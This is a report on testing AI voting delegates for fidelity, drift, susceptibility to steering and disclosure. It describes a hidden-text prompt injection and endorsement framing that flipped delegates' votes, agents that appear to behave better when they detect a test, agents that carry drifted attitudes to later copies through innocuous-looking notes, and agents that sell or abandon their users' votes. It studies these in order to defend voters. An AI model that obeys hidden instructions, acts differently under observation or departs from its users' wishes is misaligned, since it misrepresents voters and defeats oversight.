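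A user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first interviews them on that topic. Low and colleagues could therefore compare opinions that agents wrote from memory with those written after a topic interview. They measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts score 1 if their lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

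Opinions that agents wrote from memory of their users had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of their user. Longer profiles were associated with slightly more similar opinions (correlation 0.15).

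Some users run their own agents, which may use other models and prompts. Those agents' opinions were just as similar, at 0.747, so Low and colleagues suspect that language models in general tend to form similar opinions on these topics. If they're right, being able to choose a provider would protect voters less than it appears to.

The result gives reason to doubt the agents' fidelity but doesn't measure it, because nobody asked the users what they would have written. People who join a platform for debating AI policy may agree with one another, and two texts can be similar in wording and subject while taking opposite sides. Some of the similarity may also come from the platform's instructions, which require agents to open with a clear claim and to use a set sentence if the profile gives no clear view.

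The comparison also uses only 33 opinions from topic interviews and 766 from memory. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't fully explain the gap. That seems too strong, because users decide which topics are worth an interview and may hold more distinctive views on those. In a better test, users would first write their own opinions, and researchers would then compare each one with a version from memory and a version from an interview.

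Low and colleagues also tested whether Habermolt combines opinions well. For ten deliberations, they compared the winning statement with those from nine other methods. Two AI judges rated how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The platform's method did best on representation. Its statements beat those that a model wrote in a single step in 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other. A single-step method with an instruction to be specific produced the statements easiest to act on.

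They conclude that representation and specificity trade off, but the size of the trade-off depended on the judge. The specific statements won only 26% of their comparisons under the first judge but 87% under the second, where they were nearly as representative as the platform's own statements. Both judges used the agents' profiles and the opinions the agents had written, so a statement could score well by matching opinions that came more from the model than from the users.

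The most direct evidence of misrepresentation comes from users who corrected their agents. They made 15 criticisms, which led to nine saved revisions. Some thought the agent had stated their view too strongly, and one changed its description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents may overstate views because their instructions forbid hedging. Other users wanted the agent to mention a second position they held, and one couldn't understand the opinion written in their name. Rewriting didn't always fix the problem. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

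Only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so a low revision rate can't replace a fidelity test. A correction also changes only the agent's later opinions, and the user has to find and fix the same mistake in each earlier deliberation. The platform can't distinguish a user who is fixing the agent's error from one who has changed their mind, and an evaluator would need to count only the first as an error.

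### Predicting people from their type

The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) has more human choices to test against. They come from Brazucracia, a website that showed visitors pairs of proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election and asked which they preferred. In total, 267 people made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals from the candidates' programmes.

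Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models (trained them further) on the choices of half the participants. Each training example gave one choice and the person's traits, such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their traits alone. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.68% of the time, compared with 70.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same results appear in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024). The models were released in 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might do better.

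The accuracy is higher than the Stanford agents' 62%, but the two studies tested different things. The Brazilian models were not given any of the second group's own choices. A delegate built this way would give the same vote to every young, left-wing male graduate in Rio de Janeiro, including those who disagreed with the rest.

Gudiño-Rosero compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction. But both halves of the sample judged the same 67 proposals, so the models could have learned which ones nearly everybody liked. A rule that always picks the more popular proposal would be a harder baseline to beat.

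Gudiño-Rosero also used the models to estimate the whole group's preferences, measured by the fraction of pairings each proposal won (its win rate). Win rates among a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions added 7 to 10 percentage points, since there was less left to predict.

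These estimates changed little with the personal traits the models had, which suggests that much of the gain came from general popularity. The results show that a model can describe a group fairly well but often get individuals wrong. That may be enough for a fund that wants to know its investors' overall opinion, but not for a service that promises each voter a personal delegate. In one version closer to such a delegate, GPT-3.5 Turbo also had some of each person's earlier choices. The group estimates improved further, but Gudiño-Rosero does not report fidelity for individuals in that version.

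All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. Three were slightly better with younger participants, while differences between men and women varied by model. Gudiño-Rosero retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing them, so the gaps don't simply come from having more liberals in the data. The thesis concludes that the useful question is who a delegate is accurate for. Where liberals and conservatives vote differently, lower accuracy for conservatives also gives the delegate a political lean.

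The fine-tuned models' answers sometimes depended on which proposal came first. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon 7B gave the same answer in both orders more than 70% of the time, although other models were about as accurate. Without fine-tuning, the models always chose the first option. An evaluator should therefore present every choice in both orders and treat a changed answer as a failure, even if one answer matches the voter's.

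### When a profile fits several choices

An AI model's political lean can remain hidden until a voter states an opinion. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five AI models which of eleven parties to support in Japan's 2026 Lower House election. They made 36,300 queries using invented voters, each described by gender, region and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. Most also had an opinion on one of twelve issues, such as whether to amend the constitution.

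Opinions affected the models' recommendations far more than demographics did, as a voter would want. Stating a policy view could change the chance of a recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with at most seven for gender or place. But all five models mainly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-wing opinions. Opposing a constitutional amendment raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model. Reiwa and the Social Democratic Party were equally left-wing on that issue, so a voter who opposed the amendment could reasonably have chosen either of them. Four more powerful models showed the same pattern after the election.

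When the profile contained no opinions, the models did not generally lean left. Three of the five most often recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party, and the other two refused to choose more than half the time. An evaluator who tested only empty profiles would have missed the problem. The test has to include profiles that fit several choices equally well and check whether the model always picks the same one.

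Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which text the models can access. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper on its open website, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect text for AI. Models often classified party pages as journalism. If this explanation is right, a party can gain votes from AI advice by publishing more, without contacting the AI companies.

Their own data cast doubt on this. The two versions of Grok drew mostly on national newspapers, yet they had the strongest tendency to recommend the Communist Party to opponents of an amendment. The models may have learned the association in training, or a few party pages may have outweighed many news articles. Varying the sources a model can search while keeping the voter's profile fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

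No real voters took part, so the study can't measure how faithfully delegates follow their voters. Some people who oppose an amendment vote Communist, and for them the advice was correct. But if 100,000 such people would have split among four parties and their delegates all chose the same one, the other three would lose votes their supporters meant to give them. *Researchers* (2026), a University of Copenhagen news release, describes an experiment that points to a similar risk. In it, chatbots recommended some parties to fictitious voters far more often than others.

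### Testing again after months of use

A delegate that passes at launch may not stay faithful. The voter may change her mind, the provider may update the model, or the delegate's behaviour may shift with the work it does. Hall and his collaborators call this last possibility preference drift, and they looked for it in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*

The experimenters ran 3,680 sessions in which an AI model played a worker on a four-person team and summarised a technical document. In half the sessions, the manager quickly accepted the work. In the rest, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. They also varied the pay, the manager's manner and whether the worker was threatened with replacement. Each model then answered survey questions about its political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

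After the repetitive work, all three models expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The change was small, about 2% to 5% of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and also expressed more support for unions and redistribution. Pay and the manager's manner made little difference.

The shift could outlast the session. In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for future copies of themselves, and new sessions began with those notes. The copies expressed some of the same discontent even though they had only light work. The notes rarely mentioned politics, so a person who checked them for political content would probably have approved them.

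The write-up warns that the models may be acting out a role suited to the situation, and that some showed signs of recognising an experiment. The study measured survey answers rather than votes, and a change of 0.1 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale might never change a vote. Still, a similar route exists in real delegates. Habermolt's agents can add to the stored memory for a user during their regular rounds, when the user isn't there, and they use that memory to write later opinions.

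An evaluator can check for drift by repeating the held-back test every few months and comparing the delegate with a new one built from only the original profile. If the new delegate matches the voter and the old one doesn't, the old one's accumulated memory has probably changed its votes. If both miss votes that the old one used to match, the provider may have updated the model. The voter should also answer the proposals again, because if she has changed her mind, a delegate that still follows her old opinions will seem wrong to her.

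In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall calls for monitoring that would detect drift before a delegate acts on it. For important votes, the service could run both versions before casting the ballot and ask the voter to decide if the two versions produce different votes.

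## Testing whether outsiders can steer many delegates

Someone who wants to win a vote among 10,000 people usually has to persuade thousands of individuals who know and distrust different things. If their delegates all run on one model, a phrase in the proposal that makes the model more favourable could win votes from every user whose profile leaves the question open. The proposal's writer could do this without holding any votes or having access to the service, so manipulation is a question of power as well as security.

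A campaign can also try twenty drafts of a proposal on a publicly available model in an afternoon to see which wording wins, which it can't do by holding repeated referendums. Drafting is getting easier too, and *The AI Democracy Dilemma* expects this to make citizens' initiatives more frequent. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Andrew Hall imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of shareholder votes, and companies and activists study those systems instead of lobbying shareholders. If one wording moved 5% of each system's votes to the same side, it would shift four percentage points of the total vote, which could overturn any result closer than 54% to 46%.

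### Hall's delegate changes its vote

Hall's personal delegate, built on Claude Opus 4.5, had recommended voting no on the proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. Its reason was that the human rights language hid a contested ideological question outside the company's purview. The delegate's profile recorded that Hall disliked proposals that substitute ideology for evidence, but also that he preferred transparency and was sceptical of concentrated power. He had chosen the proposal as a hard case because it came amid controversy over the use of Microsoft's technology in conflict zones.

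Hall then added text to the proposal that was visible to the model but not to human readers. The hidden text falsely described the proposal as a plain request for transparency, backed by large asset managers and both main proxy advisers. The delegate now recommended voting yes, although neither Hall's profile nor what the proposal asked of Microsoft had changed.

The message appealed to transparency, which Hall's profile favoured, so a profile may not protect a voter from an author who can guess what is in it. But the message also told the delegate how to vote, and one test can't show whether the claims or the instruction determined its vote. Hall says advanced models now often detect such hidden text and object to it, though it still sometimes works. He also thinks hiding text in an important proposal would be risky for a real author. Operators can make the trick harder by giving delegates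 only the text a person would see.

Visible wording is harder to defend against. Hall tested its effect on his imitation of the proxy adviser ISS, which had agreed with ISS on most proposals. One proposal asked Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity efforts. ISS had opposed it, and the imitation did too, on the grounds that it intruded on the running of the company. Hall then added a section that described the subject as a priority for institutional investors and claimed that major asset managers had publicly supported the proposal's ideas, and the imitation switched to supporting it. Hall concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal.

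Various rewordings persuaded Hall's baseline model, which lacked the ISS instructions. The ISS imitation was probably harder to sway because its instructions gave it something to base its decision on besides the proposal's wording. Detailed instructions may therefore protect voters from outsiders, but they also give more influence to the operator who writes them.

Both reversals relied on claims about who supported the proposal. Hall recommends building delegates that discount such claims and focus on what the proposal would require. This is good advice for unverified claims, but a true endorsement from an investor the voter trusts is useful information. A delegate that can verify endorsements would serve her better than one that ignores them all.

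These are single cases from one author, and the models date from 2025. Hall doesn't report how many rewordings he tried, how often each worked, or whether the delegates always gave the same answer to the original text. *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) describes Hall's lab as moving quickly to inform AI companies and governments. Quick demonstrations suit that purpose. The two reversals show that steering is possible, but not how common it is.

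### How often wording changes an answer

Larger tests in 2026 measured framing sensitivity, how often an answer changes when someone rewords a question without changing its substance. Most of these tests didn't use voting delegates with profiles, so their rates are only a rough guide to how often such delegates would change their answers.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a dilemma about a group vote. Each model answered each version 20 times. Overall, the models chose a particular option in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% of answers to the other. This suggests that spreading voters over several providers may not protect them from being steered, because one wording can sway many models. But the effect varied between model families, and the result comes from a single dilemma in which the models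 did not represent voters.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested whether advice on high-stakes decisions changed when the same odds were described as a chance of gain or a chance of loss, such as a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure. The recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 sets of answers (32%), but it switched between yes and no in only 42 of them. The other 2,111 changes involved an answer of "uncertain".

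These changes matter for a delegate that abstains when it is unsure, as Cybergov does when its three models disagree. Suppose 52 of 100 delegates would vote yes and 48 would vote no. To defeat the proposal, a wording has to switch three votes from yes to no or turn five yes votes into abstentions. An abstention has half the effect of a switched vote, but the study suggests it is much easier to cause.

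Restating the odds in one standard form cut the changes from 34% to 7%. In the same way, an operator could rewrite every proposal in a standard form before the delegates read it. But whoever writes the standard version could then influence all the delegates at once, so voters should be able to compare it with the original.

Some changes in a model's decisions that seem to be caused by framing are ordinary instability. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, gave three small models choices drawn from moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal duties. They kept the facts the same but worded each variant to favour the option the model had first rejected. The three models changed their decisions 22%, 29% and 32% of the time.

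As a control, Hwang and colleagues also tried plain paraphrases that favoured neither side. Wording that appealed to different values flipped 36% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model, while plain paraphrases flipped 18% to 22%. More vivid descriptions flipped no more decisions than plain paraphrases did. Almost any rewording could therefore cause many of the changes that might otherwise be attributed to framing.

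Hwang and colleagues first tried the simplest defence, instructing the models to judge objectively, but the flip rate rose above 50% for all three. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce about the same rate, so either the instruction made the answers nearly random or there was a problem with the comparison. A method that adjusts the model's internal calculations cut the rates to between 13% and 21%, but operators can use it only on models whose internals they can access, which rules out most commercial ones.

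The best evidence on stronger models and real ballots comes from *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, in which Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss national referenda, using the government's official text in four languages. One model refused nearly all the short German questions, which left eight to compare. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the referenda and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, but Llama 4 Maverick did so on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. The models were more stable when the amount of detail changed, keeping 81% to 96% of their answers.

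Nobody had written these texts to sway a model, so an author who tried to might have more influence. GPT-5.4 may also have been consistent partly because it had memorized the results. Its votes matched the actual outcome in 98% of the referenda, and a model that has memorized a result can give the same answer in any language. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referenda held after a model's release, but there were few of them. An evaluator should use proposals too recent to be in the model's training data.

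Testing the proposal's text alone can also miss the effect of the wording around it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gave models two games with a choice already filled in. The models kept that choice more often when the sentence introducing it read like an instruction than when it read like permission, and the wording of that sentence mattered more than which model was playing. Shareholder ballots usually carry the board's recommendation, so an evaluator should test the complete ballot as the delegate receives it.

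Proposal writers already try to influence readers, often openly. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) used several language models to look for cues in DAO proposals about how to vote. The models found such cues in 27% to 47% of proposals, depending on the model and the set of proposals. An evaluator can therefore draw plenty of realistic test wordings from a DAO's own archive.

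When an AI writes a joint statement for a group, any participant can try to distort it through their own contribution. Gudiño-Rosero found that this was easiest when opinion was closely divided, which is also when it would matter most. The study also found that defences substantially reduced the problem.

### A test for a real service

To test a service, the evaluator rewords recent proposals in several ways without changing what they would do, and counts how many delegates change their votes. The table uses the earlier example of a DAO that might pay for advertising. The original proposal is "Spend 50,000 tokens from the treasury on advertising."

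| Version | Text | Consistent vote |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The original again | Same |
| Plain paraphrase | "Use 50,000 treasury tokens to pay for advertising." | Same |
| Appeal to other values | "Invest 50,000 treasury tokens in our community's future through advertising." | Same |
| Reversed question | "Keep 50,000 tokens in the treasury instead of spending them on advertising." | Opposite |

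The repeat shows how often votes change by chance. The reversed question identifies delegates that tend to vote yes or no regardless of what is asked. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) provides instructions that a model can use to reverse a question or swap the order of its options. People who don't know the purpose of the test should check that every version would have the same practical effect. Added claims, such as endorsements, need a separate test because a voter may want her delegate to consider them if they are true.

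The evaluator then runs every version with the same 1,000 profiles, say, and calculates the net shift that each rewording causes:

*f* = share of votes that move to yes − share that move to no

As with scattered errors, changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 6% of delegates switch to yes and 6% switch to no, 12% of votes have changed but the net shift is zero. The evaluator should subtract the net shift found in the repeat.

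The earlier margin calculation for one model extends to several. If model *j* casts a share *s*ⱼ of all votes and a wording causes a net shift *f*ⱼ among its users, the wording can carry a proposal that falls short of half the votes by a margin *m* when

*s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + … > *m*

Suppose one model casts 40% of the votes, another casts 25%, and the remaining voters don't use AI. A new wording moves 9% of the first model's users towards yes and 2% of the second's towards no. Overall support rises by 0.40 × 9 − 0.25 × 2 = 3.1 points, so a proposal with 47% support would narrowly pass. Eight of the 48 Swiss referenda had margins of less than three points, so such a shift could have changed the result in about one in six. It would rarely change the result in Compound, where the average proposal gets 89% of the votes. A service like Cybergov casts one vote with all its tokens, so a flip moves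 its whole share. For such a service, the evaluator should count the proposals on which at least one rewording flips the vote.

The average shift across wordings understates the danger, because an author would use the most effective one. The evaluator should therefore also report the largest shift. The largest of twenty results is probably partly luck, so testing that wording again with new profiles gives a fairer estimate. With 1,000 profiles and about 5% of votes changing, the net shift has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

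Delegates might also behave better when they detect a test. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, a set of notes from Hall's lab, reports that the lab's agents sometimes realise that researchers are testing them. The evaluator can reduce this risk by mixing test proposals with real ones in the service's normal channels, while making sure that no test vote counts.

People are sensitive to wording too, so it helps to show the same versions to human voters. If a wording shifts both voters and their delegates by 5%, the delegates haven't given its writer any more influence, but they have if it shifts voters by 1% and delegates by 9%.

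Hall wants AI companies to warn users when small changes in a proposal's wording flip a recommendation. A service could do this by testing a few rewordings of each proposal before the vote. If the recommendations differ, it could ask the voter to decide.

### When delegates bargain with each other

Delegates that can communicate may influence one another's votes. The Stanford class in *Training AI to Govern for Us* tried this by putting the students' agents into a simulated legislature. The agents voted on the three shareholder proposals that had most divided the class in an earlier survey. Each agent could make public statements and had 100 tokens to offer other agents for their votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software locked in its vote. Students could watch their agents' reasoning but couldn't intervene.

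One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared least about, then spent the tokens on influence over the other two. The student said this trade matched his preferences better than anything else in the run. Nobody had told the agent to trade this way, and Hall, Fleming and Mayhew accept that it may have been a fluke. A fidelity test would count a vote sold against the student's preference as an error, even though he approved of the deal. Evaluators of delegates that bargain therefore also need to ask how much voters care about each issue and what they would give up.

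Another student's agent changed sides, for no clear reason, on the proposal she cared about most. She wondered whether she had given it too little personality to defend her position under social pressure. If so, a profile should record how strongly a voter holds a view as well as the view itself.

Many agents paid others that were already voting their way. This looks wasteful, because buying a vote changes the result only if the vote would otherwise have gone to the other side. Paying an ally can make sense when deals are binding, since it stops an opponent from buying the vote later, but several students noticed that the payments didn't seem to be based on this kind of reasoning.

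The binding deals are more worrying than the agents' poor strategy. A secret ballot discourages vote buying because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. Software that enforces the deal guarantees the seller's vote, so a rich outsider could buy votes from thousands of delegates without trusting any of them. An evaluator should find out whether a service's delegates can accept payment or promise votes, and whether the voter has to agree first.

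Bargaining could also favour voters with better models. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew mention research in which agents running on smaller models negotiated worse deals for the people they represented, who often didn't notice. In a legislature of agents, two people with one vote each could have unequal influence because one can afford a better model.

Delegates can influence one another by copying as well as by trading votes. In a Free Systems demonstration, three forecasting agents each had to commit to an answer before seeing the others'. This prevents copying, but it doesn't help if all three read the same misleading text. It is also unsuitable for a legislature, whose members are supposed to respond to one another.

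*NomicLaw* (2025), an earlier simulation, offers some measures for studying such influence. AI agents proposed rules, argued for them and voted over several rounds, and the study tracked how often they returned a vote to an earlier supporter and how often they changed their votes. Agents changed their votes between rounds 72% of the time in groups that mixed different models, compared with 43% in groups that used a single model. Agents in single-model groups were more likely to return votes to earlier supporters. The results varied a lot within both kinds of group, so these numbers may not hold elsewhere.

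One classroom run can reveal behaviour worth testing for, such as selling votes or abandoning a voter's main concern, but not how often it occurs or what causes it. The tokens had no value outside the simulation, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew also don't know how much the results depended on the number of proposals, the supply of tokens and the way deals were enforced. They suggest twenty more runs that vary these factors. A failure that never appeared in twenty runs of the same design could still occur in up to about 14% of runs.

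A useful next experiment would be to run the same agents on the same proposals many times, both with and without deals. If fidelity fell when deals were allowed, the evaluator could ask voters which of the changed votes they would have agreed to sell. Giving a few agents extra tokens in some runs would show how much influence money can buy.

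## Deciding what must be disclosed, and to whom

Testing a delegate requires information that its operator and provider hold. An evaluator needs the standing instructions to tell who might be steering the votes, and the model's version to tell whether an earlier test still applies. Some of this information should be public, some should go only to the voter, and the rest should go to an independent auditor who can see confidential records and publish conclusions about them.

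### A value and a property

Transparency can be a value in a voter's profile or a property of the system that runs the delegate. Andrew Hall's profile, for example, included a preference for companies to disclose more. A system is transparent if outsiders can find out which instructions and model the delegate uses and how it has voted. Scepticism of concentrated power can also be a value or a system property. A delegate with that value might vote against giving a company's founder extra votes per share, while a system with that property doesn't let any one company change the votes of many delegates.

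A delegate can vote for transparency and against concentrated power even if the system running it is secretive and centralized. Suppose a million shareholders have profiles like Hall's, and one company runs all their delegates on one model under secret instructions. Every delegate follows its profile and votes for disclosure and against powerful founders. Yet the company could change all million votes overnight, and no voter could find out how. Hall's own situation was a milder version of this, because he wrote the profile but a commercial provider controlled the model. Conversely, a voter who trusts management and dislikes disclosure rules could run an open model on her own computer and publish its instructions.

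An evaluator can check whether a delegate values transparency by removing that value from its profile and seeing whether its votes on disclosure proposals change. To check whether the delegate is itself transparent, she can ask whether a stranger could obtain its instructions and whether one company could rewrite them for everybody. An operator that advertises delegates "committed to transparency" may mean only that their profiles include the value.

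### The case for a glass box

Disclosure makes it possible to hold someone responsible for a bad vote. If 10,000 delegates approve an advertising campaign that their voters would have rejected, the cause might be an edit to the instructions, a model update or poor profiles. Without a dated record of each, the operator and the provider can blame each other.

Disclosure also lets voters contest decisions they wouldn't otherwise know software had made. In *Position*, a paper on AI and due process, Rane warns that people affected by a decision often can't tell that AI was used in it. Low and colleagues worry that agents could quietly distort collective outcomes while making participation look broad. Even a voter who checks her delegate can't see some biases, because they appear only across many votes. One wrong vote for management looks like an accident, but an auditor with 10,000 records could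 see that most of the errors favour management.

Fulay and colleagues support their call for disclosure with the work of Brandon Garrett, a Duke University law professor who studies due process. Due process is the right to fair procedures when a government acts against someone's liberty or property. Garrett argues that this right means little if the government uses "black box" systems that nobody can fully interpret or that haven't been tested for reliability. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he recommends interpretable "glass box" systems for government decisions. The article's examples of government AI include identifying crime suspects and deciding who is eligible for health benefits.

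Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* that, in criminal justice, the government should have to justify using any system that lawyers, judges and jurors can't fully understand. They also dispute the common belief that such black boxes are more accurate, citing computer science research in which glass boxes, the systems people can understand, did better.

Fulay and colleagues think AI voting needs similar safeguards because shareholder votes also take place under strict legal rules. The analogy is loose, since a private delegate that votes a shareholder's shares wrongly doesn't take away her liberty, as a government can. But like someone refused a health benefit, she can't dispute the reason for a decision if nobody tells her what it was.

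A bigger problem for the argument is that a language model is not a glass box. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) uses the term for systems whose rules are learned from data but can still be inspected, at least by experts. Even a simple statistical formula can become too complicated to follow if it has thousands of variables. Language models have billions of parameters, and nobody can work out a voting policy by inspecting them. Publishing the instructions and the model's name reveals what went into a decision, but not how the model reached it.

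An operator could still use a glass box for the step that decides the vote. The language model would answer factual questions about a proposal, and a short rule would turn the answers into a vote. For the DAO member who wants low spending and prefers software development to advertising, the rule might start at zero and work like this:

- subtract 1 if the proposal spends treasury money
- subtract 1 more if the money is for advertising
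- add 2 if it is for software development
- add 3 if it repairs a serious security flaw

The delegate votes yes if a proposal's total score is above zero. An advertising campaign scores −2 and gets a no, ordinary software work scores 1 and gets a yes, and paying for an urgent repair scores at least 2. The member can change any of the numbers, and she can see whether the model has mistaken advertising for software.

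This rule is crude because it gives a small grant the same score as one that empties the treasury. If the operator estimates the rule's numbers from past votes, it may also reproduce biases in those votes. Still, an evaluator can run the fidelity test on both such a rule and the ordinary delegate. If the rule matches the voter's own votes about as often as the delegate does, there is little reason to accept the black box.

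### A disclosure schedule

The table sets out what each audience should see.

| Item | Voter | Auditor | Public | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Full text | Full text and all past versions | Full text | One changed phrase can move votes for every user |
| Model version and changes | Notice before each change | Version, settings and the means to rerun votes | Version and date of each change | A test result applies only to the version tested |
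| Reasons for each vote | Her own delegate's | A sample without names | None, unless the service votes as one block | She can correct a misreading, but the reasons may reveal her politics |
| Aggregate voting record | Totals | Individual votes without names | Totals, once voting closes | Errors that lean one way appear only across many votes |
| Ownership and funding | Owners, main funders and largest clients | Contracts and payments | Owners, main funders and largest clients | A conflict of interest could affect every vote |
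| Test results | Her delegate's score and the average | All data, including the test proposals | Averages, including for separate groups of voters | Voters can compare services before choosing one |

The table omits the profile because, by default, only the voter should see it. An auditor can do most of an audit with invented profiles or those of volunteers.

Standing instructions contain nobody's personal data, so publishing them poses little risk to privacy. The operator should publish the aggregation rule with them, including whether it rounds predicted preferences to a yes or a no. Revel and Pénigaud want designers to make choices like these explicit so that people can judge whether they are legitimate and, where relevant, consent to them.

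The text of an instruction may not reveal its effect. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) simulated votes on American policy issues, comparing models that imitated a person's likely vote with models that weighed the person's short-term and long-term interests. Giving more weight to long-term interests brought votes closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues, but moved them towards the model's default positions on topics without clear agreement. Many voters would accept the instruction "consider my long-term interests" without realising that it gives the model more influence over the questions people disagree about most. The operator should therefore publish test results for the instructions as well as their text.

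Before changing models, the operator can test the old and new versions on past proposals. Suppose the new version changes 12 of 200 votes, 10 of them towards management and two against. Only 6% of the votes change, but management gains a net eight votes, or four percentage points. The operator should report both figures and keep the old version for any vote already under way.

Even totals can reveal how someone voted. If a service reports 640 yes votes among all 1,000 users and 639 among the 999 who joined before June, the newest user must have voted yes. So besides reporting only on large groups, the operator has to avoid publishing totals for groups that differ by only a few people.

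Disclosing funding is easier. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto. A service that casts votes should disclose at least as much, including any payments from companies or people whose proposals it votes on.

The main risk with test results is selective reporting. An operator could run ten tests and publish only the best result, so it should register each test with the auditor beforehand. It also shouldn't see the test proposals in advance, because it could adjust the delegates to pass the tests.

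Fulay and colleagues would rather build standard infrastructure for auditable AI votes than write new regulations after each failure. At a minimum, services should keep records in a common format. An auditor could then combine records from several services and look for shared errors.

### Two records that didn't help

In the Stanford simulation where students' agents traded votes, each student could watch two screens, one showing the whole group's votes and deals and the other showing the private log of the student's own agent. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a student who watched her agent vote against all her preferences and couldn't work out why. She could see the log, but the agent had written little in it about its reasoning.

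At every turn, the software sent each agent the session history, the current vote count, any offers and the number of tokens it had left. A log that also saved this input would have been more useful, because the student could have rerun the decision without a particular offer to see whether the vote changed.

Hall's earlier experiment had the opposite problem. He gave several Claude agents different goals and a fixed pool of tokens that was too small to satisfy them all. The agents could propose policies, debate, vote and write their own constitution. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents spent almost all their debating time on procedural amendments and wrote that they could no longer track the weaknesses they had created in the procedures.

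Reading 10,000 words takes about 40 minutes at an ordinary pace, and working out how the clauses interact would take much longer. This was a single experiment, so it doesn't show how common such growth would be. But a service whose agents or staff can keep adding rules could end up publishing instructions that are nearly useless to voters.

An evaluator can test whether a disclosure informs people. She gives one group of voters the delegate's instructions and its reasons for some past votes, gives another group nothing, and asks both to predict how the delegate will vote on ten new proposals. If the first group does no better, they have learned little from the disclosure about how the delegate votes. The test would detect both records that contain too little information and records that are too long.

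### Why ballots are secret

A secret ballot discourages vote buying and protects people from employers or relatives who might punish them for how they vote. If a delegate sends its voter a signed notice that it voted yes, she can show it to a vote buyer, or an employer or relative can force her to show it.

The profile could also serve as a receipt for a vote buyer. If a delegate always casts the same vote from the same profile, a buyer could pay people to install a profile he wrote, and he would then control their votes on every future proposal, which would be cheaper than buying votes one at a time.

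This objection is a good reason to keep individual records from the public, but each voter can still be shown her own. The operator can show her the vote in a form she could easily fake, such as ordinary text on a screen, so that a vote buyer can't rely on it as proof. She should also be able to change her profile or vote privately until voting closes, so that even a genuine notice doesn't prove which vote will be counted.

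Cryptographers have designed a similar protection for direct votes, called minimal anti-collusion infrastructure (MACI). Voters sign their votes with a digital key, which they can secretly replace, and send the encrypted votes to a coordinator. A voter who wants to cheat a vote buyer can replace her key and then let the buyer watch her cast a vote with the old key. The coordinator will discard that vote. The coordinator has to prove that the total is correct but can read the individual votes, so voters must rely on it to keep them secret.

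Secrecy matters less when a vote is already public. DAO votes usually appear on a public blockchain, and American mutual funds have to publish how they vote. For a fund, or for a service like Cybergov that votes with one large block of tokens, a full public record adds little risk of bribery and makes either one much easier to check.

### Buterin's private stewards

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed in a post on X that AI delegates be made private from the start. He called the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian, but argued that AI could improve democratic governance if people used it well. A personal agent, or steward, would handle most of the DAO votes that its user has no time to study. If it was unsure how the user would vote, it would give them the relevant context and ask.

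Buterin had already warned that "without privacy, governance becomes a social game", as quoted in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*. In February he asked for privacy for both the voter's identity and the information that the agent uses, according to Rodrigues (2026) in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*.

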